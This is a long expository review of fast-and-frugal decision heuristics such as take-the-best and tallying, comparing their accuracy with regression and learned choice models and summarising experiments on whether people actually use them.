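# Fast-and-Frugal Heuristics in Human Choice, and Whether Learned Models Can Represent Them

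## Simple choice rules and learned models of choice

Fast-and-frugal heuristics are simple rules for judging and choosing that use only part of the available information. For example, a shopper might compare two phones only on battery life and buy the one that lasts longer. Researchers have mostly studied when people use these rules and how well they work. More recently, computer scientists have recorded which of two options people pick, fitted statistical models to those choices, and used the models to predict further choices or to align AI systems with what people seem to want. If people made those choices by following simple rules, a model may be unable to express the rules even if it predicts the choices well.

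### Bounded rationality and satisficing

Traditional economic theory assumes an "economic man" who knows the options, has a stable ranking of outcomes and can calculate which option leads to the best one. Herbert Simon, who founded the study of bounded rationality, saw no evidence that people make such calculations in choices of any complexity, or that they could. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he set out to replace this picture with a model of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing power that people and other organisms have. The term "bounded rationality" followed in 1957. It now covers a wide range of theories that depart from perfect rationality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*.

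Simon's simplest method was to sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house might settle on $15,000 as an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it. This rule accepts both $16,000 and $25,000, though any sensible seller would prefer $25,000. Simon pointed out that sellers often can't choose between such offers, because offers arrive one at a time and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. He later called procedures of this kind "satisficing", a blend of "satisfying" and "sufficing". They can greatly reduce the number of options to examine. In two chess positions that Simon worked through, looking only for moves that led to clearly won positions cut about 10^24 legal continuations to fewer than a hundred worth examining.

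In his account of bounded rationality, Simon argued that minds are limited and that a simple procedure can do well in an environment that suits it. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, complain that psychologists took up the first point and dropped the second. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, distinguish bounded rationality from what they call optimisation under constraints, in which a person gathers information until the next piece would not be worth what it takes to get it. Working out when to stop can take more knowledge and calculation than solving the original problem.

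In *Heuristic decision making*, Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011) define a heuristic as a strategy that ignores part of the information, with the aim of deciding faster, with less effort or more accurately than more complex methods. People may use heuristics consciously or unconsciously. The definition leaves open whether ignoring information makes a decision worse, which Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier treat as a question to answer case by case.

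### Five rules and one pair of patients

Suppose that one kidney is available and two patients need it. The person choosing between them thinks that four pieces of information matter, which psychologists call cues and computer scientists usually call features. The table lists them in this person's order of importance.

| Cue | Patient A | Patient B | Favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Years of life the transplant should add | 12 | 11 | A |
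| Dependents | 1 | 2 | B |
| Years on the waiting list | 6 | 8 | B |
| Serious past crimes | 0 | 0 | neither |

Each rule below specifies which cues to look at, when to stop looking, and how to decide.

Take-the-best goes as follows:

1. Search: compare the patients on the most important cue not yet checked.
2. Stopping: if they differ on it, stop. If they do not, go back to step 1.
3. Decision: choose the patient whom this cue favours. If the cues run out, guess.

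The patients differ by one year on the first cue, so the choice is A, and the other three cues are not used. A would still be chosen if B had five dependents and had spent twenty years on the waiting list. This is what psychologists mean when they call take-the-best non-compensatory. The original version in Gigerenzer and Goldstein starts with a recognition step, in which a person who has heard of only one of the two objects chooses that one. This step does not apply when both options are fully described.

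Tallying drops the order of importance:

1. Search: compare the patients on every cue, in any order.
2. Stopping: stop when no cue is left.
3. Decision: count the cues in favour of each patient and choose the one with more. If the counts are equal, guess.

B wins by two cues to one. The size of each advantage is irrelevant, and so is the importance of the cue.

A value threshold treats all values of a cue above some level as the same. The heart-attack decision tree that Todd and Gigerenzer describe contains one: a doctor asks whether the patient is older than 62.5, and how much older makes no difference. Because a value threshold only changes how a cue is read, it needs another rule to do the choosing:

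1. Search: look at a cue and turn each patient's value into a yes or a no, for instance "any dependents?" or "more than five years waiting?"
2. Stopping: treat two equal answers as a tie, then stop or continue as the other rule requires.
3. Decision: apply the other rule's decision step to the answers.

Tallying with these two thresholds reverses the result. Both patients have dependents and have waited more than five years, so B no longer has an advantage on either cue, and A wins by one cue to none.

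A difference threshold looks at the gap between the options instead. Luan, Schooler and Gigerenzer (2014), in *From Perception to Preference and on to Inference*, compare it to the smallest difference that a person can perceive between two lights or two weights. In its cue-by-cue form, which the technical literature knows as a lexicographic semiorder, it resembles take-the-best with a stricter test for stopping:

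1. Search: take the cues in order of importance and work out how far apart the patients are on each.
2. Stopping: stop at the first cue on which the gap reaches the threshold, and skip any cue with a smaller gap.
3. Decision: choose the patient whom this cue favours. If no gap is large enough, guess.

With a threshold of three years for added life and one for dependents, the chooser skips the first cue, stops at the second and picks B. The two kinds of threshold can also occur together. In interviews about kidney allocation by Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), reported in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, one participant distinguished only between having dependents and having none, and also ignored a two-year gap in waiting time. Someone who did both here, and also ignored the one-year gap in added life, would run out of cues and have to guess.

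The weighted-additive rule uses everything:

1. Search: read every cue and multiply its value by a weight.
2. Stopping: stop when no cue is left.
3. Decision: add up the products for each patient and choose the higher sum.

Suppose the weights are 4 for each added year of life, 3 for each dependent, 1 for each year of waiting and −5 for each crime. A scores 48 + 3 + 6 = 57 and B scores 44 + 6 + 8 = 58, so B gets the kidney. A's extra year of life is worth 4 points, while B's extra dependent is worth 3 and B's two extra years of waiting are worth 2. Neither of B's advantages alone outweighs A's, but together they do, and in this sense the rule is compensatory. Unlike tallying, the rule also responds to amounts. If the transplant added thirteen years to A's life, A would win 61 to 58, but the tally would still be two to one for B.

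### Models fitted to recorded choices

A learned model of choice starts from a record of a person's choices, in which each entry lists the cue values of two options and which one the person picked. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, describe what is learned as a response function, which takes a pair of options and returns the probability that the person chooses the first. A probability is more useful than a single predicted choice because people do not always answer the same question in the same way. To fit a model, a researcher picks a family of response functions and searches it for the one whose predictions come closest to the recorded choices.

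The most common families are value models, which give each option a score of its own and predict the choice from the difference between the two scores. In the Bradley-Terry model, the standard example, the formula is

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

where s(A) and s(B) are the scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Put in the sums from the weighted-additive example, 57 and 58, and A's chance is about 27%. With thirteen added years for A the difference becomes +3 and the chance about 95%. Only the difference counts, so adding a hundred points to both patients changes nothing. The overall size of the weights does matter: divide them all by ten and A's chance in the original pair rises to about 48%, which would describe someone with the same priorities who answers almost at random when patients are this close.

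Value models differ in how they compute the score. A linear value model multiplies each cue by a weight and adds the products. Combined with the Bradley-Terry formula, this is logistic regression on the differences between the options. The arithmetic is the same as in the weighted-additive rule, but the rule describes what a person does, while the model is a formula fitted to the resulting choices. A neural value model replaces the weighted sum with a neural network, which can represent nonlinear relations between cue and score. For example, a first dependent can add a great deal to the score and a second almost nothing. A linear model given a plain count of dependents must add the same amount for each one. A researcher could supply "any dependents" as a separate yes-or-no cue, but would have to know about the threshold beforehand.

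Both kinds of value model compute A's score without using any information about B. A pairwise model takes both patients as input at once, eight numbers in the kidney example, and doesn't have to score either of them. It can therefore represent operations that only make sense for a pair, such as skipping a cue because the two patients differ only slightly on it. It can also represent a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a pattern that no assignment of single scores can produce.

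### Inference and preference

Gigerenzer and Goldstein built take-the-best for questions such as whether Hamburg or Cologne has more inhabitants. Answering such a question is an inference, because it has a right answer, which a census can supply. Right answers also make it possible to measure how good a cue is. A cue's validity is R / (R + W), where R is the number of pairs in which the cue favours the right option and W is the number in which it favours the wrong one. Among the larger German cities, a city with a top-league football team is bigger than a city without one in 87% of pairs, so the validity of that cue is 0.87. Take-the-best, as its inventors defined it, checks cues in order of validity.

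Who should get the kidney is a question of preference, and Cousins and colleagues count kidney allocation among the domains with no "ground truth". Even if moral questions have right answers, there is no agreed list of them from which to count R and W. The order of cues in the table above is therefore just the chooser's own ranking, and nothing in the data could show that it is mistaken. The same problem arises for thresholds. Luan and colleagues took the difference threshold from research on preference and applied it to inference, where they could ask what size of threshold leads to accurate judgments. They note that accuracy is difficult to define for preference.

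So evidence about one kind of choice does not necessarily apply to the other. If take-the-best picks the larger city as often as a more elaborate method does, that is a good reason to use it for cities, but not to decide between patients on a single cue. The reduction in effort may not generalise either. Gigerenzer and Goldstein studied inference from memory, in which a person has to recall each cue, whereas someone comparing two patients on a screen can see every cue.

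The word "accuracy" therefore has two meanings. A rule is accurate if it leads to right answers about the world, whereas a learned model is accurate if it predicts what a person chose. The usual measure for a model is out-of-sample accuracy, the share of correct predictions on cases not used to fit it. A model could have perfect out-of-sample accuracy even if the person it predicts is wrong about every city in Germany.

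### Three questions to ask of a model

The model's family of functions, not the data, determines whether it can reproduce the choices at all. If no setting of the weights makes a linear model treat one dependent and two dependents alike while still separating one from none, more recorded choices will not help.

Even if a model family can represent a choice rule, the fitting procedure may fail to find it from a realistic amount of data. To reveal the "any dependents" threshold, the data must include pairs in which one patient has no dependents and the other has one, and pairs in which one has one and the other has two. In enough of these pairs, the other cues must be balanced closely enough for dependents to decide the choice. Volunteers can answer only a limited number of comparisons before they get tired or careless, and a very flexible model can fit the careless answers as if they were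 a real pattern.

A model can predict choices accurately without showing which rule produced them. Tallying, the difference threshold and the weighted-additive rule all gave the kidney to B, so that choice alone cannot distinguish them. More pairs will often help, but may not. In *One-Reason Decision Making*, Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008) state a theorem that, for yes-or-no cues, a weighted sum performs exactly as take-the-best does if each weight is larger than the sum of all later weights, as with 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A linear model with such weights could predict every choice of a person who never looked past the first cue that differed, even though its formula describes someone who weighs every cue. The model would have excellent accuracy but poor process fidelity, the degree to which a model reaches its predictions by the steps the person took.

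## Comparing city sizes: how rules that ignore information match regression

Census data show which of two German cities is larger, so a researcher can test any method of judgment on every pair and count its mistakes. Gigerenzer and Goldstein did this with the 83 cities that had more than 100,000 inhabitants after reunification, which make 3,403 pairs. They recorded nine yes-or-no cues for each city and calculated the validity of each cue. The table gives each cue's validity and its values for Hamburg and Cologne.

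| Cue | Validity | Hamburg | Cologne |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National capital | 1.00 | no | no |
| Former exposition site | 0.91 | yes | yes |
| Team in the top football league | 0.87 | yes | yes |
| On the Intercity rail line | 0.78 | yes | yes |
| State capital | 0.77 | yes | no |
| One-letter licence plate code | 0.75 | no | yes |
| University | 0.71 | yes | yes |
| In the industrial belt | 0.56 | no | no |
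| In former East Germany | 0.51 | no | no |

The validity for football comes from pairing each of the 15 cities that had a team in the top league with each of the 68 that did not, which gives 1,020 pairs. The city with the team is larger in 892 pairs and smaller in 128, so the validity is 892 / (892 + 128), or 0.87. Two of the smaller cities with teams, Leverkusen and Saarbrücken, account for 60 of those 128 pairs.

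A cue with high validity can still be of little use. The national capital cue is never wrong, because Berlin is the largest city, but it separates only the 82 pairs that include Berlin. The football cue separates 30% of all pairs, and the university cue, which is less reliable, separates 51%.

Take-the-best compares Hamburg and Cologne one cue at a time. Neither is the national capital, and they tie on the exposition, football and Intercity cues. The fifth cue separates them because Hamburg is a state capital and Cologne isn't, so take-the-best correctly picks Hamburg, which has about 700,000 more people. It never reaches the next cue, a one-letter licence plate code, which would have favoured Cologne (K) over Hamburg (HH). Tallying counts both cues, which cancel out, so it has to guess.

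### The 1996 simulation

Few people know all nine facts about all 83 cities, so Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people with different amounts of knowledge, from those who recognised no cities to those who recognised all of them and knew every cue value. They simulated 500 people for each of 504 combinations of recognition and cue knowledge. Recognition was itself a good cue. In a pilot study, 26 Chicago undergraduates said which German cities they had heard of, and these were larger than the unfamiliar ones in about 80% of comparisons. Recognition was equally accurate for the simulated people.

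Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared take-the-best with five methods that use every available cue, including tallying and multiple regression. Regression is the standard statistical method for finding the weights that best fit known outcomes. They gave only regression the actual city populations, which it used to fit its weights. Averaged over the levels of knowledge, take-the-best was right in 65.8% of pairs, regression in 65.7% and tallying in 65.6%. Take-the-best looked up 5.9 pieces of information per pair, out of a possible 20.

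Two of the other methods did worse, at about 62%, because they subtracted points for each "no". Most German cities have more noes than yeses, so a familiar city could score lower than one the simulated person had never heard of. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein made these two methods choose the recognised city first, the gap disappeared. Take-the-best was most accurate, at about 77%, when the simulated person had not heard of every city, because someone who has heard of all 83 can't use recognition to tell them apart.

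The methods therefore performed similarly in 1996 partly because they all used recognition. The simulation also tested regression on the same cities used to fit its weights, so it did not show how well the methods would do on new cities.

### Twenty environments

Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999), in a chapter of *Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart*, dealt with both problems. They removed recognition by assuming that every object is familiar, and they added 19 more environments, which are sets of objects with several cues and a known outcome. The smallest had 11 ozone measurements from San Francisco, and the largest had 395 fish, with the number of eggs as the outcome. Others covered house prices, homelessness in American cities and the attractiveness of famous men. Most came from statistics textbooks, which use them as examples of good applications of regression. Czerlinski and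 colleagues turned each numerical cue into a yes or a no by splitting it at the median.

Czerlinski and colleagues tested each method in two ways. In the first, the methods learned from all the objects and judged the same objects. In the second, the methods learned from a random half of the objects and judged the other half. The researchers repeated this second test 1,000 times, with a new random split each time. Tallying only had to learn which direction each cue points. Take-the-best also had to learn the order of the cues, and regression had to estimate a weight for each cue that accounts for its overlap with the others.

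The table shows the percentage of correct choices on known objects, followed by the percentage on new ones.

| Environment | Take-the-best | Tallying | Regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German cities | 74 / 72 | 74 / 71 | 74 / 71 |
| Chicago school dropout rates | 65 / 60 | 64 / 62 | 72 / 54 |
| Professors' salaries | 80 / 80 | 75 / 75 | 83 / 80 |
| Average of all 20 | 75 / 71 | 73 / 69 | 77 / 68 |

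Of the three methods, regression had the best average on known objects and the worst on new ones. Todd and Gigerenzer also report these averages, and note that take-the-best looked up only 2.4 cues per pair on average, while the other two methods used all the available cues, an average of 7.7.

The dropout data show how regression can go wrong. Chicago had 57 public high schools and the researchers had 18 cues, so regression had to estimate 18 weights from about 28 schools. On the remaining schools it did little better than a coin. The choice of method could have affected policy too. When fitted to all the schools, regression gave the most weight to the percentages of Hispanic students, students with limited English and Black students. Take-the-best ranked attendance first, followed by writing and social science scores. A school board that trusted the regression might have spent its money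 on English classes, on the strength of weights that predicted poorly. (Neither ranking shows what causes students to drop out.)

Take-the-best's three-point lead over regression depends on the median split, which discards much of the information in a numerical cue. When Czerlinski and colleagues supplied the exact numbers, both methods were right in 76% of new pairs. So the evidence that take-the-best matches regression on problems of this size is stronger than the evidence that it beats regression.

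### Dawes's improper linear models

Tallying had already done well against regression in the 1970s. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) distinguished proper linear models, whose weights give the best possible prediction of an outcome, from improper ones, whose weights are set some other way, such as by making them all equal.

In one dataset, Dawes used only two cues to predict whether a couple was happy. He subtracted how often they argued from how often they had sex, so he had no weights to estimate. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) reports that 28 of 30 happy couples had a positive score. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan had compared equal weights directly with regression, using data on students' grade averages. Czerlinski and colleagues report that predictions from equal weights correlated 0.60 with the actual grades,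 against 0.57 for regression weights tested on new students. Equal weights also did better in two of three other prediction tasks.

In a talk, *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes went further and chose the weights at random, keeping only the correct sign for each. In a variety of situations, these random models predicted better than human judges, and even better than linear models fitted to the judges' predictions.

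Weights this crude can work because moderate changes to the best set of weights make little difference to the predictions, which decision researchers call a flat maximum. Czerlinski and colleagues cite a calculation for a single cue that correlates 0.7 with the outcome, where making the cue's weight 30% too large or too small adds only 4% to the unexplained error.

A wrong sign is a more serious mistake. Dawes left the signs to human judges, who would know, for example, that good test scores go with good grades. Czerlinski and colleagues objected that even experts have to learn this somehow, so they made tallying estimate the signs from the training half. This is partly why its accuracy fell from 73% to 69% on new objects. Wrong signs were most common among weak cues. When the researchers dropped every cue with an estimated validity of 0.7 or less, tallying's accuracy rose to 71%, the same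 as take-the-best's.

### Why ignoring information can help

Suppose that a researcher could draw many samples of schools and fit the same method to each. The predictions for a given school would differ from sample to sample, and statisticians call the amount by which they differ the method's variance. The average prediction might also differ from the truth, and this gap is the method's bias. If the method predicts a quantity, its average squared error is

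bias² + variance + noise

where the noise is variation that no method could predict from the cues.

Tallying gives every cue equal weight, so it is biased wherever some cues matter more than others. But its variance is low, since a new sample can only change the direction of a cue. Regression can represent any set of weights, so it has less bias, but its variance is higher because every weight changes with the sample. More observations reduce the variance but not the bias, so regression should catch up as data accumulate. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, found this pattern when they reanalysed the house price data (22 houses and ten cues). Take-the-best predicted better after 20 training pairs, and regression predicted better after 100. Their test was easier than a test on new houses, because the same house could appear in both the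 training pairs and the test pairs.

Czerlinski and colleagues cite simulations from 1971 in which regression needed about 50 objects to start beating equal weights when there were four cues, and about 100 when there were ten.

The order of cues in take-the-best involves the same trade-off. Ranking cues by validity treats each cue separately, even if two of them carry nearly the same information. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a test in which researchers tried every order of the nine German city cues, 362,880 in all, and kept the one that worked best on half of the cities. On the other half, this order was less accurate than the ranking by validity.

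Low variance alone does not make a rule accurate. A rule that always chose the city whose name comes first in the alphabet would have no variance. A rule's bias must also cause little error, and this depends on the environment.

One option dominates another when it is at least as good on every cue and better on at least one. Munich dominates Cologne because it has every favourable feature that Cologne has and is also a state capital, so take-the-best, tallying and any weighted sum with positive weights all choose Munich. Cologne and Frankfurt have the same values on all nine cues, so any method that relies on these cues has to guess. The more pairs of these two kinds an environment contains, the less the methods' scores can differ. Gigerenzer and colleagues put the ceiling for the 20 environments at 85% correct on average, which is the score of a method that memorised the outcome for every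 combination of cue values and was tested on objects it had already seen.

Take-the-best also does well when cue weights fall steeply. If each weight exceeds the sum of all later ones, it makes the same choices as the best linear model. Gigerenzer and colleagues found this structure in only four of the 20 environments, so this structure can't explain most of the results.

Gigerenzer and colleagues report two further results, proved by Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage, about the number of cues. Giving each of N objects a different combination of yes-or-no answers takes at least log₂ N cues, so eight objects need at least three. Martignon and Hoffrage call information scarce when there are no more cues than this minimum. In most environments with scarce information and fewer than 1,000 objects, take-the-best is more accurate than tallying, because tallying has few cues to correct a mistaken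 one. Additional cues help tallying more than take-the-best, and if an environment contains every possible imperfect cue, tallying gets every pair right. Take-the-best also does well on the 83 German cities, although information there is not scarce in this sense, since there are nine cues and log₂ 83 is about 6.4.

### Comparisons with other learning methods

Regression is only one way to use all the information. Chater, Oaksford and colleagues (2003) point out in *Fast, frugal, and rational* that regression assumes cues combine by simple addition, which is correct only in a restricted set of cases. A rule that matches regression may therefore still fall short of the best possible inference.

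Chater and colleagues ran a new competition on the German cities with four learning methods from cognitive psychology and artificial intelligence. Two of the methods store past pairs and compare new ones with them. The nearest neighbour method copies the answer from the most similar stored pair, while the generalised context model weights all stored pairs by their similarity to the new one. The third method was a small neural network with nine inputs, two hidden units and one output. The fourth, C4.5, builds a decision tree by repeatedly dividing the pairs on the most informative cue. They varied the share of pairs used for training and tested every method on all of the pairs, including the ones it had trained on.

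Take-the-best outperformed the other methods when data were limited and was almost level with them when data were plentiful. The authors describe the task as "a poor discriminator between algorithms". The lead on small samples may also depend on which methods take-the-best is compared with. Chater and colleagues cite simulations by Persson and Juslin in which a method that works from stored examples and ridge regression, which penalises large weights, both beat take-the-best when data were limited. Gigerenzer and colleagues also report that, across the 20 environments, a Bayesian network, which estimates how the cues depend on each other, beat take-the-best by up to three percentage points. One of the Bayesian methods in that comparison took days of computing time.

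Chater and colleagues also question whether take-the-best is fast. Looking up fewer cues saves time if a person retrieves them one by one, but a system that processes all nine cues in parallel could finish sooner than one that checks after each cue whether it can decide. People combine many cues rapidly when they perceive speech or control their movements. Recalling facts about cities may be slower and more sequential, but Chater and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether it is.

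### Heuristics as extreme priors

In *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), Gigerenzer and Brighton conclude from this line of research that "less information, computation, and time can in fact improve accuracy". Parpart and colleagues dispute this. They built models that change gradually from regression into a heuristic, and looked for the point where the predictions were best.

Their first model starts from ordinary regression. For each pair, code a cue as +1 if it favours the first option, −1 if it favours the second and 0 if the options tie, and code the outcome as +1 or −1. Regression finds the weights w that minimise ‖y − Xw‖², the squared error on the training pairs, where X contains the cue codes and y the outcomes. Ridge regression minimises

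‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖²

in which the second term is the penalty on large weights and θ sets its strength.

Using the penalty is equivalent to assuming, before seeing any data, that each weight comes from a normal distribution (the prior) with mean zero and variance η². The penalty's strength is θ = σ²/η², where σ² is the variance of the noise in the outcomes. A narrow prior therefore means a heavy penalty, and an infinitely wide one gives ordinary regression.

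To derive tallying, Parpart and colleagues assume that the direction of each cue is known, and cut off the half of each normal distribution that has the wrong sign. They then let η shrink towards zero. All the weights shrink too, but dividing every weight by the same number leaves the same option ahead, so the proof can use w/η. As the prior narrows, the training data have less and less influence on this ratio. In the limit, its expected value for every cue is √(2/π), or about 0.8, which is the mean of half of a standard normal distribution, with a plus or minus sign according to the cue's assumed direction. Since all cues now have weights of equal size, the model makes the same choices as tallying.

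Take-the-best requires a second model. Both heuristics judge each cue separately, whereas regression adjusts its weights for overlap between cues. If many state capitals also have universities, regression divides the credit between the two cues. The second model has a prior that gradually removes this adjustment:

1. Make one copy of the outcome for each cue, so nine copies for the cities, and predict each copy from all nine cues. Each copy then has one direct weight, for its own cue, and eight cross-weights for the others.
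2. Apply the prior to the cross-weights only. With no prior at all, every copy yields the same prediction as ordinary regression.
3. Strengthen the prior until the cross-weights reach zero. Each copy now depends on its own cue alone, and the direct weight becomes 2v − 1, where v is the validity of the cue.
4. Convert the nine predictions into a choice. One option is to follow the prediction that is furthest from zero. Another is to count the positive and negative predictions and go with the majority.

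With Hamburg as the first city and Cologne as the second, seven of the nine predictions are zero. The state capital cue gives 2 × 0.77 − 1 = +0.54, and the licence plate cue gives −(2 × 0.75 − 1) = −0.50. The prediction furthest from zero is +0.54, so the first decision rule chooses Hamburg, as take-the-best does. The second rule counts one positive and one negative prediction, so it guesses, as tallying does.

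So the prior accounts for only part of take-the-best. It makes the model ignore the overlap between cues, but the model uses only one cue because of the decision rule in step 4, which Parpart and colleagues chose separately.

Parpart and colleagues tested both models on the 20 environments from 1999. The first model predicted best at an intermediate strength of the prior in every environment, whether it was trained on 10, 20 or 115 pairs. The second model also did best between the extremes in all 20. In the first model, the end of the scale that corresponds to regression beat tallying, whereas in 1999 tallying had beaten regression. They explain that their model was given the directions of the cues in advance, so it could not get them wrong. This suggests that regression's earlier losses to tallying came largely from weights with the wrong sign.

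These results are good evidence against the idea that discarding information is better than any way of using it. They suggest that the heuristics do well because their built-in assumptions are roughly right for many environments, and that a model with the same assumptions applied less rigidly does better still. Take-the-best can still predict as well as ordinary regression from a small sample, a finding that Parpart and colleagues reproduced with the house prices. Their more general argument, that extra information can only help, applies to a Bayesian model whose prior is correct. The best strength for the prior in the simulations was also identified from accuracy on the test pairs. Someone with a new problem would have to choose a strength beforehand and could choose a bad one.

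Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2020), in *Robust priors for regularized regression*, found a way to make a bad choice less costly. Ordinary ridge regression pulls every weight towards zero, which amounts to a prior belief that the cues are useless. They pull the weights towards a heuristic instead, by minimising

‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w − w_prior‖²

For tallying, w_prior gives every cue a weight of the same size, with the signs and the common size estimated from the training data. For take-the-best, the researchers also scale the cues by powers of two in order of validity, so that each cue can outweigh all those below it combined. The model is ordinary regression when θ is zero and the heuristic when θ is very large. In tests with 50 training pairs from each of the 20 environments, these models remained accurate at every value of θ, while ridge regression got worse when the penalty was high. A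 prior made by shuffling regression's own weights among the cues did not prevent this loss of accuracy. Take-the-best and tallying can therefore be useful priors for a statistician even if nobody makes decisions that way.

### From a rule that works to a rule that people use

Gigerenzer and Goldstein stated that their simulation assumed that people use take-the-best and did not test whether they do. The rule's accuracy can't show that people use it, because many other methods score within a few percentage points of it on the same problems.

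People must learn the order of the cues from limited experience, since nobody works through 1,020 pairs of cities to find the validity of the football cue. When Czerlinski and colleagues let take-the-best estimate the order from only ten objects, its accuracy on new objects was about 66%. A variant that checks cues in random order got 65%, although it learned the cues' directions from half of each environment. For someone with little experience of a subject, then, ranking the cues may bring almost no benefit.

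Parpart and colleagues leave open two explanations of how people choose. People may use heuristics because the better intermediate models are too demanding to compute. Or the brain may have a workable way of weighing all the information, and heuristics fit people's choices only because they resemble what it does. Experimenters could distinguish the two with pairs on which they predict different choices, or with a record of which cues people look at before choosing.

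## Laboratory tests of whether people use take-the-best

Experimenters can test whether people follow take-the-best's search and stopping steps by hiding the cues, charging a small price to reveal each one, and recording which ones people buy.

### Buying information about shares

Bröder (2000), in *Assessing the empirical validity of the "Take-The-Best" heuristic*, asked people to play stockbroker and predict which of two fictional companies' shares would be more profitable. For each pair, they could buy up to four yes-or-no cues, such as whether a company was well established. When the cues were expensive, about 65% of participants made choices that fitted take-the-best. When the cues were cheap or free, only about 15% did. Bröder found no condition in which everybody used the rule, even though the experiments favoured it by telling participants how valid each cue was and letting them buy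 cues only in order of validity.

Newell and Shanks (2003), in *Take the Best or Look at the Rest?*, let people buy cues in any order. In their first experiment, 16 participants practised on 60 pairs of shares with all four cues displayed. They then judged 120 pairs, paying 1p for each cue they chose to see. Half of them earned 5p for each correct prediction and half earned 10p, so information was relatively expensive for the 5p group. Newell and Shanks counted how often people bought another cue after finding one that separated the shares. The 5p group did so on 15% of the trials where they bought any cues, and the 10p group on 64%.

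The 15% figure overstates how closely the 5p group followed take-the-best. Two of its eight members bought nothing and guessed on more than two-thirds of the trials, and several others searched in the wrong order. Only one of the 16 participants followed take-the-best almost exactly. The correct order was hard to learn because the cues had validities of 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.69, and 60 practice pairs are too few to reveal such small differences.

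Newell and Shanks therefore told the 12 participants in their second experiment which cues were most useful. Ten of them searched in the right order, but the group still bought needless cues on 44% of trials. Some participants blamed chance in the task. The program picked the winning share at random, with probabilities based on the cues, so a share with four favourable answers could still lose to one with none. After a few such losses, these participants did not trust one cue on its own.

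A third experiment, with 24 people, removed the chance element, so the share with the higher value always won. Newell and Shanks report that 75% of participants adhered to take-the-best. That is 12 of the 16 people who ranked the cues correctly and searched in that order, and it includes one who guessed on 86% of trials. Without that person, 11 of the 24 participants searched in order and bought an unnecessary cue on fewer than 20% of trials, roughly the allowance Newell and Shanks made for slips.

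Stopping early paid well in this task. Take-the-best would have earned £3.50 over the 120 pairs, compared with about £3.00 for guessing every time and £1.20 for buying every cue. One participant bought all four cues on every trial and earned 75p, while another who was equally accurate never bought an unnecessary cue and earned £3.47.

The third experiment also contained eight pairs on which take-the-best gives the wrong answer, because the less valid cues together outweigh the first cue that differs. On the computer, 11 of the 24 participants got all eight wrong. Newell and Shanks later showed the same people the same pairs on paper, with every cue visible and free, and only two got all eight wrong. Many participants had evidently relied on one cue because the others cost money.

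Bröder and Newell (2008), in *Challenging some common beliefs*, review experiments from both their laboratories and conclude that people start out wanting to be well informed and have to learn that they can safely ignore some information, which some never do. In one of Newell's experiments, 38% of participants kept paying for a cue that was objectively useless.

### Inferring a rule from choices alone

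When all the cues are on the screen, participants don't buy any, so the researcher has to infer the rule from their choices. People make mistakes whichever rule they use, but different rules lead to different patterns of mistakes.

Suppose four cues have validities of 0.80, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.55. A person who uses the weighted-additive rule might weight each cue by how many percentage points its validity is above chance, which gives weights of 30, 20, 15 and 5. The table shows how often people who use each rule should choose option A on three types of item.

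| Item type | Cues favouring A | Cues favouring B | Take-the-best | Weighted-additive | Tallying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | first, second | third | 90% | 97% | 90% |
| 2 | first | second | 90% | 73% | 50% |
| 3 | first | second, third, fourth | 90% | 27% | 10% |

The take-the-best column uses an error rate of one choice in ten for all three types, because the first cue alone decides every choice. The weighted-additive column uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference between the sums divided by ten. A leads by 35 points on the first type and by 10 on the second, so errors should be more common on the second. B leads by 10 on the third. Tallying produces a tie on the second type, where each option has one cue in its favour, and selects B on the third.

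Now suppose that someone answers 20 items of each type and chooses A 18, 18 and 17 times. Of these 60 choices, 53 agree with take-the-best. If the person slips at a constant rate e, the probability of this record is

(1 − e)^53 × e^7

which is highest when e is 7/60, or about 12%. The same calculation for the weighted-additive rule, with its error setting also adjusted to suit this person, gives a probability more than half a million times smaller. A researcher would class this person as a user of take-the-best.

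Items of the first type could not by themselves have shown which rule a person used, however many were added. Both rules favour A, and each can account for 18 choices out of 20 with a suitable error rate. These items help only when compared with items of the second type, because someone who weighs and adds should make more mistakes when the sums are close. In 2014, Hilbig and Moshagen built this difference in error rates into a classification method and applied it to product choices based on expert ratings.

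Many experiments contain few items on which the rules predict different choices. With four yes-or-no cues there are 16 possible options and 120 possible pairs. Pachur (2022), in *Strategy selection in decisions from givens*, used all 120 pairs with one set of weights and found that take-the-best and the weighted-additive rule predicted different choices on only ten. Someone who weighed every cue without error would therefore choose the option take-the-best predicts on 92% of the pairs. Take-the-best and tallying differed on 36 pairs.

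Pachur also tested whether his participants made more mistakes when the sums were close. A constant error rate described them better, so the difference between the first and second item types may help less in practice than it does in the table. Partly for this reason, he added response times to the analysis, because the rules differ in how long a choice should take as well as in which option should be chosen.

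### Memory, payoffs and the number of cues

Recalling cues takes effort, which can discourage people from using more of them, just as a price can. Bröder and Schiffer (2003), in *'Take The Best' versus simultaneous feature matching*, compared people who had to recall the cues with people who could read them from a screen. They classed 44% of those who recalled the cues as users of take-the-best, compared with 20% of those who read them.

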